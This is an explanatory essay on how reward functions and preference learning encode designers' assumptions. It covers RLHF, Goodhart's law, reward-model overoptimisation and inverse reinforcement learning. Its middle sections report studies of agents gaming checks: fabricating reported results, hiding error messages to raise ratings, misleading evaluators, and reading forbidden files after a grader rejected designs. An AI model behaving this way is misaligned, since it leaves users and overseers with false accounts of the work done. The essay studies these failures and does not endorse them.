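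In a laboratory, people choose the assay, the procedure that measures the property of interest, and the threshold for a positive result. A nanobody that attaches to a piece of spike protein on a plastic plate may not protect a patient. The threshold affects the number of apparent discoveries. If 92 useless designs gave readings that varied in a bell curve around 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold of 0.14 would produce about two false positives on average, and a threshold of 0.16 would produce about 0.1. But the higher threshold would also miss more designs that attach weakly. Researchers can repeat the promising tests to catch false positives, but they rarely retest the designs they rejected.

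### New answers and new frameworks

A system can go beyond its designers by finding an answer they didn't know, or by revising the framework they used to ask the question. The Riemann proof, AlphaZero's play and the two successful nanobodies are new answers. Although the multiplication algorithm contradicted the experts, it is also a new answer, because it relies on the same definition of a step and the same way of counting steps. Passing Hassabis's proposed test with a 1911 cutoff would require a new framework, because general relativity changed what physicists meant by gravity.

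Games, experiments and proof checkers leave different amounts of room for ideas that depart from the accepted framework. AlphaZero can't propose a better game than chess, because the rules of chess would forbid the moves. An assay may produce a reading that makes no sense under the accepted theory, but someone then has to take the reading seriously. Lean is more permissive, since mathematicians can define a geometry in which Euclid's parallel postulate fails and prove theorems about it without changing Lean's axioms. But Lean can't provide a reason to prefer one consistent definition to another.

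Sceptics may object that even the most surprising theorem only draws out what the axioms already contain, and in one precise sense they are right. A theorem holds in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, so adding it to them rules out none of those structures. A laboratory result, by contrast, can rule out possibilities that theory left open.

But nobody knows everything that follows from what they know. If a proof takes 100 steps with ten options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the axioms don't show which to try. Mathematicians narrow the search partly by inventing definitions and constructions. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes research as working through examples, guessing at intermediate results, finding out why they are wrong and "carving out the right definitions". Without a good definition, a proof may be too long for anyone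 to find. The sceptic can rightly reply that a definition is only an abbreviation, which could be replaced everywhere with the longer expression, but the axioms don't determine which abbreviations are worth having.

Some of the 2026 proofs contain inventions of this kind. OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof uses a new code, a way of writing an answer so that a few spot checks reveal errors. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, as calling the code "completely new" and "bizarre", unlike the two codes specialists would have expected. People can use such inventions. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week of an AI system's disproof of an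 Erdős conjecture in May 2026, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

In other cases the key idea came from people. Morrison and colleagues had defined lasagna modules years before OpenAI's model used them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems, but still called the solutions "deeply creative". The reply to the sceptic therefore succeeds for new constructions within existing theories. None of these results replaced the basic concepts people had used to state the problem.

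People also chose the problems. Tao (2026) observes that anyone can produce unlimited open questions, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi, but most would teach mathematicians nothing. Lean would accept a correct proof about that digit as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A system that searched for whatever Lean accepts would need another way to judge which theorems are worth proving, and at present people provide that judgment.

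## How a reward expresses its designer's assumptions

A chess result or a Lean proof settles whether a system succeeded, but most of what people want from AI systems, such as helpful advice, has no such checker. Developers therefore train these systems with a reward intended to measure how well the system did. Like a thermometer reading, a high reward is good evidence only if the assumptions behind it are true. Unlike taking a patient's temperature, however, training changes the thing being measured, because it alters the system's behaviour in whatever way raises the reward.

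### From an aim to a formula

A designer starts with an aim, chooses an observable proxy that usually goes along with it, and writes a formula that turns the observation into a number. She checks the formula against the situations she can imagine. Training then searches for the behaviour with the highest number, including in situations she did not imagine. If the proxy and the aim diverge in any situation the system can reach, training may well find that situation. The hospital software also used a poor proxy, cost for medical need, but no training process was pushing patients' costs up.

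The best-known example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers wanted a program that would finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it, but the researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the program raced. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

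The assumption, which was about the players as much as the game, had been reasonable for humans, who mostly try to win the race and hit targets on the way. The circling boat had the higher score, so someone had to look at what it was doing to discover the mistake.

Designers often add points along the way because the true measure of success tells a learner too little. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe how experts replace a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else, which is hard to learn from, with a more detailed formula that they find by trial and error. Such additions are called shaping rewards, and DeepMind (2020) notes that they can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version of a potential-based reward, the designer gives every position s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and pays the system for the change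 when it moves to a new position s′:

F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a boat can circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly. If each target were worth 100 points, every circuit would add 300. Potential-based reward shaping instead assigns a value to each state and rewards the change in value from one state to the next. These changes add up to zero around any closed loop, so circling would earn nothing. The method corrects only the rewards given on the way to the goal, and the designer still has to describe the goal correctly.

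The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. Taken literally, the law is too pessimistic, because a measure can remain useful for some time after it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues set out to find how long it remains useful when the measure is a reward that a model learns from people's judgements.

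### Learning a reward from comparisons

Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to many such choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

To turn choices into scores, developers need a theory of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two answers, then:

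P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b). When the rewards are equal, a judge is equally likely to choose either answer. When they differ by 1, the judge has a 73 per cent chance of choosing the answer with the higher reward, and when they differ by 2, the chance is 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, since the formula uses only the differences between rewards.

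A developer who uses this method to learn what is good assumes a good deal about the judges:

- Each answer has one value, which is the same for every judge.
- Judges choose the worse answer only through random error, and they do so more often when the two values are close.
- One judge's errors are independent of another's.
- The judges have seen everything that affects an answer's value.
- They choose the answer that the developer wants more of, rather than, say, the more confident one.

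Comparisons can contradict some of these assumptions. If judges prefer a to b 73 per cent of the time and b to c 73 per cent of the time, the formula implies that they will prefer a to c 88 per cent of the time. If they prefer c to a instead, no set of rewards can fit all three results. Disagreement between judges is harder to spot, because a 60–40 split between two groups with firm opinions looks the same as a 60–40 split among people who all find the choice difficult.

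Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the judges' choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". Suppose that 60 per cent of judges value answer Y at 1 and answer X at 0, while the other 40 per cent value X at 10 and Y at 0. If each judge always chooses the answer she values more, Y wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and the fitted rewards satisfy:

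r(Y) − r(X) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The mean values are in the opposite order:

Y: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

X: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The choices would have been the same whether the minority valued X at 0.1 or at 1,000. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the mean values from comparisons alone, however many it receives. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These students would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students a great deal.

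The outcome also depends on how individual judges make mistakes. If each judge's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the majority, whose preference is mild, would choose Y only 73 per cent of the time, while the minority would almost always choose X. Y would then win about 44 per cent of the comparisons, and the fitted reward would put X ahead by about 0.25. The judges' values are the same in both versions, and a developer who has only the pooled choices can't tell which version is closer to the truth.

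Mean value is not obviously the right aim either. It requires comparing how much each person cares, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who fits a single reward to everyone's choices has already adopted some way of weighing one group's wishes against another's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify what that way is. If judges compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted reward ranks the answers by their average share of wins, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose that 60 per cent of judges rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The table gives each answer's share of wins:

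| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Of the three answers, B gets the highest reward, although most judges prefer A to both B and C. If the developer had left out C, which hardly anyone likes, A would have come first, so the ranking depends partly on which answers the developer chose to show. Judges can also gain by lying. If the judges who prefer A pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win.

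Disagreement of this kind affects real reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested the models on prompts that other researchers had designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1 per cent of the prompts. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so for 3.7 per cent, but was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of values for each answer instead of a single one, and scored answers by the bottom of the range. This reduced the 25.1 per cent to 13.4, but lowered accuracy about helpfulness by two percentage points.

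### How far one can optimise a reward model

Even if all the judges agree and choose well, a reward model trained on their choices can still be wrong about answers unlike those they compared. Measuring this effect requires a great many judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

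One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score from the small reward model. The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. To compare amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues measured how far the new distribution of answers, π, had moved from the original one, π₀, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

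KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y. For best-of-n sampling it comes to ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score, starting from zero, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α describes the early benefit of optimising, and β describes how strongly errors in the reward model come to outweigh it. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. It returns to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million answers, where the answer the reward model scores highest would be no better on average than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and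 more comparisons reduced the problem.

Random error in the reward model can't explain why quality eventually falls. Suppose that the model's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. Then the expected quality of an answer with score t is:

t × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the variance in answers' quality equals the variance in scoring error, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected quality of 4. A higher score still predicts a better answer, but expected quality rises only half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues think that the fall in quality under heavy optimisation comes mainly from answers outside the range on which they trained the reward model. If longer answers were always better within that range, the model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.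 Theorists who prove that a learner will be accurate assume that future cases will resemble past ones, and optimising against a reward model makes this assumption false.

The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment could measure the gap between a reward model and the choices it learned from, but not the gap between people's choices and what they want.

Later researchers found much the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The missing piece was how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing the best of many answers whose qualities follow a bell curve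 with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they show that the possible gain in true quality is limited to roughly:

σ√(2 × min(K, ln M))

Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100 million doubles ln M, which raises this limit by only about 41 per cent (a factor of √2). Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large model, true quality grew with the square root of ln M, as the theory predicts. Collecting more judgements of the same kind therefore improves a reward only slowly.

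According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), OpenAI published an account in April 2026 of a reward model that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with this reward model learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models, which also learned to do so.

### Judges who see only part of the work

A judge who rates an AI assistant often sees only a summary or log of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10 to the user, a failure with a visible error message −4, and a failure with a hidden message −8, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. Not trying is worth 0. When the log is empty, the judge thinks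 there is a 25 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75 per cent chance that it didn't try, so she rates the log at 0.25 × (−8) = −2.

| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 | 3 |
| Tries and hides any errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −2 |

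Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. The judge is honest and never misreads a log, but she isn't suspicious enough. If she put the chance of a hidden failure above 50 per cent, she would rate an empty log below a visible error, and hiding errors would no longer earn the assistant a higher rating.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally prints no message, but the assistant can choose to produce a detailed log that the user would rather not read. A judge who takes silence to mean that the assistant did nothing will reward the log.

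Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. They prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, at least one failure must occur whenever the policy with the best ratings has a higher average rating than the truly best policy but a lower average true value to the user. The average rating minus the average true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the policy with the best ratings, so the judge must overestimate the assistant more than she would under the truly best policy, underestimate it less, or both.

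A developer who knew exactly what the judge believed could correct for some of this. In Lang and colleagues' four small tests, this correction led to the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. But a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. The judge's ratings therefore depend only on an average of the values of these two cases, and even unlimited feedback is consistent with a reward that strongly favours the error-hiding command. More judgements based on the same logs can't resolve this underdetermination.

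Judges may also misjudge an answer even when they see all of it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more persuasive. They distinguished whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and how the reward used in training scores it. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. After the model was trained with a general reward model, the share of its answers that evaluators approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, although it was hardly more accurate. They accepted 70.2 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 46.7 per cent. In a programming task, where students had ten minutes and could run their own tests, the share of wrong answers accepted rose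 from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind what had looked like strong evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The reward model had never received the story, so it could reward convincing arguments but not correct answers. The model in training received a story cut so short that, in about 87 per cent of cases, it lacked the information needed to work out the answer. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. When they used the newer model with the shortened text, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result.

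The original study is therefore weak evidence about well-run training. It is better evidence that a model may learn arguments that fool real people when its reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. It also shows how easily a false assumption gets into a reward. The training reward was supposed to reflect correctness, and according to Chandna and colleagues, the published paper doesn't mention that the story was missing.

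### Tests, rubrics and model judges

Developers now also use rewards that need no human judge for each answer. For example, a program earns a reward if it passes a set of tests, or a language model grades an essay against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Automatic tests avoid the problem of persuasion, but they rest on assumptions about how people write programs. If a wrong program written in good faith has a 20 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, three tests will let through only 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of such programs. But a program that finds the file of expected answers and copies them will pass however many tests there are.

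*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. In one task, an AI agent had to prepare data, train a small model and report its accuracy. The checker confirmed that the report contained numbers in the right places and that a model file existed. The agent, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, read the checker's code, worked out that the checker never opened the model file, then made up plausible numbers and saved an empty file. The designer of such a checker assumes that the reported numbers come from a trained model, which is nearly always true when someone fills in the report honestly.

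Thaman tested 13 models, which hacked between 0 and 13.9 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but had much less reinforcement learning, hacked 0.6 per cent of the time. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Simple precautions, such as removing the agent's access to the grader's files, cut the hacking rate by 87.7 per cent without reducing the number of tasks solved. So many weaknesses are easy to fix once someone has thought of them. But some models that almost never hacked the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, where honest work was less likely to succeed.

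Rubrics and model judges have some of the same problems as human judges. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model judge is only as reliable as its own ability, the quality of its rubric and its resistance to instructions planted in the text it grades. It also reports that Anthropic had to undo part of a training run in which agents had learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Admitting uncertainty is usually a sign of honesty when people aren't rewarded for it. The agents had also begun to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned.

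A model may know that its behaviour isn't wanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed cheating when asked about it. METR, which tests AI models, concluded that the models understood what users wanted. In a case from CheatBench, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein in a simulated work assessment, and the checker had rejected seven of its designs. The agent wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action.

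Phan and colleagues tested nine current agents in September 2026. Each task made clear that the user expected honest work, but also left a clue to a way of cheating. In one task, for example, an agent had to work out a photograph's location from what it showed, but the image's metadata pointed to a file with the coordinates. Trying to read the file counted as cheating, but noticing the clue did not. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the cheating rate ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the clues than current models and cheated less often even when they found one.

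These figures are much higher than Thaman's, but the two can't be compared directly because Phan and colleagues planted opportunities to cheat and count any attempt to break the user's reasonable expectations, whether or not it would fool a grader. Small changes to the set-up also affected how often agents cheated. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated on 41.6 per cent of tasks when it ran in its developer's own software and on 96.6 per cent in a general-purpose alternative. In a chess task, cheating was much rarer when one sentence was reworded so that the agent had to show its ability against "other players" instead of the best chess programs. Telling an agent to do its own work often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after this reminder. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score means only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planted.

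Detecting reward hacking also takes judgement. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), researchers often rely on language models that read an agent's reasoning afterwards and decide whether it cheated. Researchers can instead build small artificial worlds in which they know the true aim. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes text-based games with an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one, which also measures whether it behaved safely. In several games, leading models with no training on them scored well on the observed reward and badly on the hidden one. Training smaller models by reinforcement learning did not correct the problem, because they settled on a rewarding strategy before they had ever tried the safe one. In a game about whether an agent lets people switch it off, some agents got a high hidden reward, but only because they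 misunderstood how the game worked.

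## Why behaviour does not reveal goals without assumptions

A developer can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people want from what they do, instead of writing a reward by hand. The method starts with behaviour and looks for the reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximises a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested that it might help machines learn tasks from experts. A machine that only copies a driver will drive no better than she does, but one that infers her goal may do better, or cope with a road she never drove on.

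Behaviour can test a claim about a person's goal only together with an assumption about how that person chooses. Duhem's argument about physics experiments applies here, with the goal as the hypothesis and the method of choosing as the auxiliary assumption. If a man who supposedly wants to lose weight eats cake every day, he may not want to lose weight, or he may want to but choose badly.

### If we know how people choose

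Most algorithms assume that people choose the best option, or that they usually do. In the common "Boltzmann-rational" version, the probability of an action a is proportional to:

e^(βQ(a))

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after choosing a, and β measures how consistently she picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models.

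Even if the assumption is true, several rewards may fit the behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. They proposed preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour is better than the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule excludes the zero reward, but the behaviour provides no support for the rule, which chooses between explanations that fit equally well.

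Potential shaping, which designers use to give a learner harmless hints, creates a less obvious ambiguity. Let γ be the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Give every situation s any number Φ(s), and change the reward R for moving from s to s′ to:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long sequence of situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions come to:

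[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Everything after the first Φ(s₀) cancels. The person starts from s₀ whatever she does, so the change raises or lowers the value of all her options by the same amount and leaves the best behaviour the same. For example, ignoring discounting, suppose one walker enjoys only the summit, while another also enjoys each metre of ascent and equally dislikes each metre of descent. On a round trip the ascents and descents balance, so both walkers choose the same route, and nobody can tell from the route which walker took it.

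Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave open, however much of the data one has:

| Data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of a perfectly rational person | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
| Behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping, and changes that keep each action's average reward the same |
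| Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with Boltzmann errors | Only the rewards for impossible events |
| The same comparisons without errors | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments almost everything except their order |

A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal how much more she values one option than another, while a judge who makes none reveals only the order. Suppose someone chooses cake over fruit 73 per cent of the time and fruit over salad 88 per cent of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gaps in value are about 1 and 2, so if salad is worth 0, fruit is worth 2 and cake 3. She should therefore prefer fruit to a coin toss between cake and salad, which is worth 1.5. The order alone wouldn't settle whether she should. But the calculation works only if her mistakes follow the formula.

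*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for continuous states and actions, proving that, in a fixed environment, only potential shaping and the rewards for events that never occur remain undetermined.

Many of these ambiguities are harmless, because if every reward that fits leads to the same action, it doesn't matter which is right. But they can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose that someone who steps east on ice slides due east, north-east or south-east with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1. A reward of −1 for due east and 2 for each diagonal also averages 1, so the two rewards lead to the same behaviour on ice. On dry ground, a step east always lands due east, which is worth 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned in one environment may lead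 to almost any behaviour in another where actions have different effects. They suggest observing people in several environments, which would distinguish the two rewards in this example.

### If we don't know how people choose

Real people forget things, put things off and misjudge probabilities, often in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational someone is. They call the method of choosing a planner, a function p that turns a reward R into a policy. If π is the person's actual policy, an explanation fits when p(R) = π. Their theorem is:

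for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π

The proof takes one line. Choose the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any goal.

Suppose that someone takes cake when she could have had salad. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of cake | Value of salad | How she chooses | What would please her |
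|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and likes cake | 1 | 0 | Takes what she values most | Cake |
| She is perfectly anti-rational and hates cake | −1 | 0 | Takes what she values least | Salad |
| She is weak-willed and prefers salad | 0 | 1 | Takes the sweetest thing on offer | Salad |
| She doesn't care and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake | Either |

The anti-rational explanation is absurd, but no further choice would refute it. If she takes ice cream over soup tomorrow, an observer can conclude that she hates ice cream too. The weak-willed explanation isn't absurd, and an observer could adjust it to fit any later choice too. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer can't help, whereas in the ice example one walk on dry ground would have settled the question.

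Inferring a person's goals from her behaviour is harder when her beliefs are also unknown. She may have taken a slice of cake, for example, because she thought it was sugar-free. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this uncertainty in AI systems, whose behaviour may not reveal what they believe about the world or what they are trying to do.

Guessing wrong can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some possible reward for which its loss is at least half the maximum possible loss. If values range from −1 to 1, serving the wrong dish can mean a loss of 2. A helper that tosses a coin limits its expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees less.

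A machine could also misread behaviour it has caused. If a machine that assumes people are rational shows someone a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product, it will infer that she wanted the product. The purchase is equally consistent with the advertisement having overridden her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that gives even a small probability to the rational interpretation may expect to gain by changing people so that they want something easy to provide.

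### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Learning algorithms usually deal with no-free-lunch results by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not rule out the anti-rational cake hater. They measure simplicity by program length, the Kolmogorov complexity K.

Take any explanation (p, R) that fits. A program can reproduce the person's behaviour by running the planner on the reward, which requires very little extra code:

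K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a few bits

A program for her behaviour can in turn become a planner that ignores its input. Pairing this planner, h, with a reward of zero gives the habit explanation:

K(h, 0) ≤ K(π) + a few bits

The habit explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than any other, including the right one. The same is true of the explanation that she maximises a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 otherwise.

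Reversed goals are also cheap to describe. Let −p be a planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then does what p would do. Then:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Two minus signs turn a rational cake lover into an anti-rational cake hater. If they add ten bits to the program, and each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the cake lover is 1,024 times as likely. But a difference this small depends on the programming language. In a language with a short command for finding the smallest number and none for finding the largest, the cake hater could be simpler. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, since the habit explanation runs about as fast as any program that produces the behaviour.

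Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much longer than the habit explanation. They argue that this explanation must describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable explanation would have to include the strength of the bias in each case, whereas under the habit explanation nothing counts as a bias.

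This argument is weak, because an explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. Brains may contain something like goals and planning, and describing these could take less space than any other description of the behaviour. A few laws of physics are shorter than a list of past events, yet we learn more from them. If human behaviour is similar, the habit explanation would have to contain the right explanation, and would therefore be slightly longer.

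Even so, the theorem causes more trouble for goals than similar arguments do for physics. An engineer predicting an eclipse doesn't care how a theory divides its content between laws and starting conditions, as long as the prediction is the same. But a system that helps someone has to distinguish behaviour that expresses her goals from behaviour that is a mistake, because it should serve the goals and correct the mistakes.

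### If the assumption is almost right

In practice, developers choose a model of how people make decisions and hope it is close enough. If the model is wrong, the algorithm will still produce a definite reward, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this need not be the person's own. Suppose a weak-willed person prefers salad but takes cake on nine days out of ten. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 will estimate that her reward for cake exceeds her reward for salad by ln 9, or about 2.2. Observing her for another year would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

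Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, calculate how large such errors can be. Their measure of the distance between two rewards is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. They prove that any error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. So can an error about the effects of people's actions, such as thinking someone is walking on ice when the ground is dry.

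For example, say a traveller can go straight to her hotel, which she values at 1, or stop at a museum on the way, which she values at 0. She goes straight there. Her discount rate is 0.90, but the observer thinks it is 0.91. One reward that fits her behaviour gives her 0.91x for entering the museum and −x for leaving it one step later. The value of the detour is then:

with the assumed rate: 0.91x − 0.91x = 0

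with the true rate: 0.91x − 0.90x = 0.01x

If x is 200, the detour is worth 2 at the true discount rate, so a machine that adopts this reward and later learns that rate will send her to the museum.

The example is extreme, because it requires rewards of 182 and −200 that almost cancel. If the observer knew that the reward for each step was between −10 and 10, the error would be at most 0.1 and the machine would still send her straight to the hotel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid it, but the observer would then have to rule out the right ones. The discount rate is also a realistic source of error, since published estimates for people vary a good deal.

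Small errors in the record of someone's behaviour can also reverse a conclusion about what they prefer. A person who slightly prefers cake to salad might choose cake 50.1 per cent of the time, and one who slightly prefers salad might choose cake 49.9 per cent of the time. Confusing such weak preferences may matter little, but Skalse and Abate show that requiring every reward to have a certain minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

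Some mistakes do no harm. If the observer is wrong only about β, the inferred values will all be off by the same factor, but their order will be right.

When people are still learning what they like, how much we can infer from their choices depends on how we assume they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of a film service whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the service assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn what to recommend by guessing that her latest choice is her favourite. But no algorithm can reliably learn how much she values the other genres, because she would settle on thrillers whether comedies were nearly as good or much worse. If the service instead assumes that her choices become Boltzmann-rational as she learns, and knows β and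 the sum of all the values, it can estimate each value from how often she chooses each genre. The stronger assumption lets the service learn more from the same choices, provided it is true.

### Where the assumptions could come from

People infer one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. This is consistent with their theorem, because the assumptions supply information that behaviour alone does not. If developers could state these assumptions or teach them to a machine, it could make the same inferences. For instance, the assumption that people rarely choose what they hate when they are free to choose otherwise rules out the anti-rational cake hater but not the weak-willed person.

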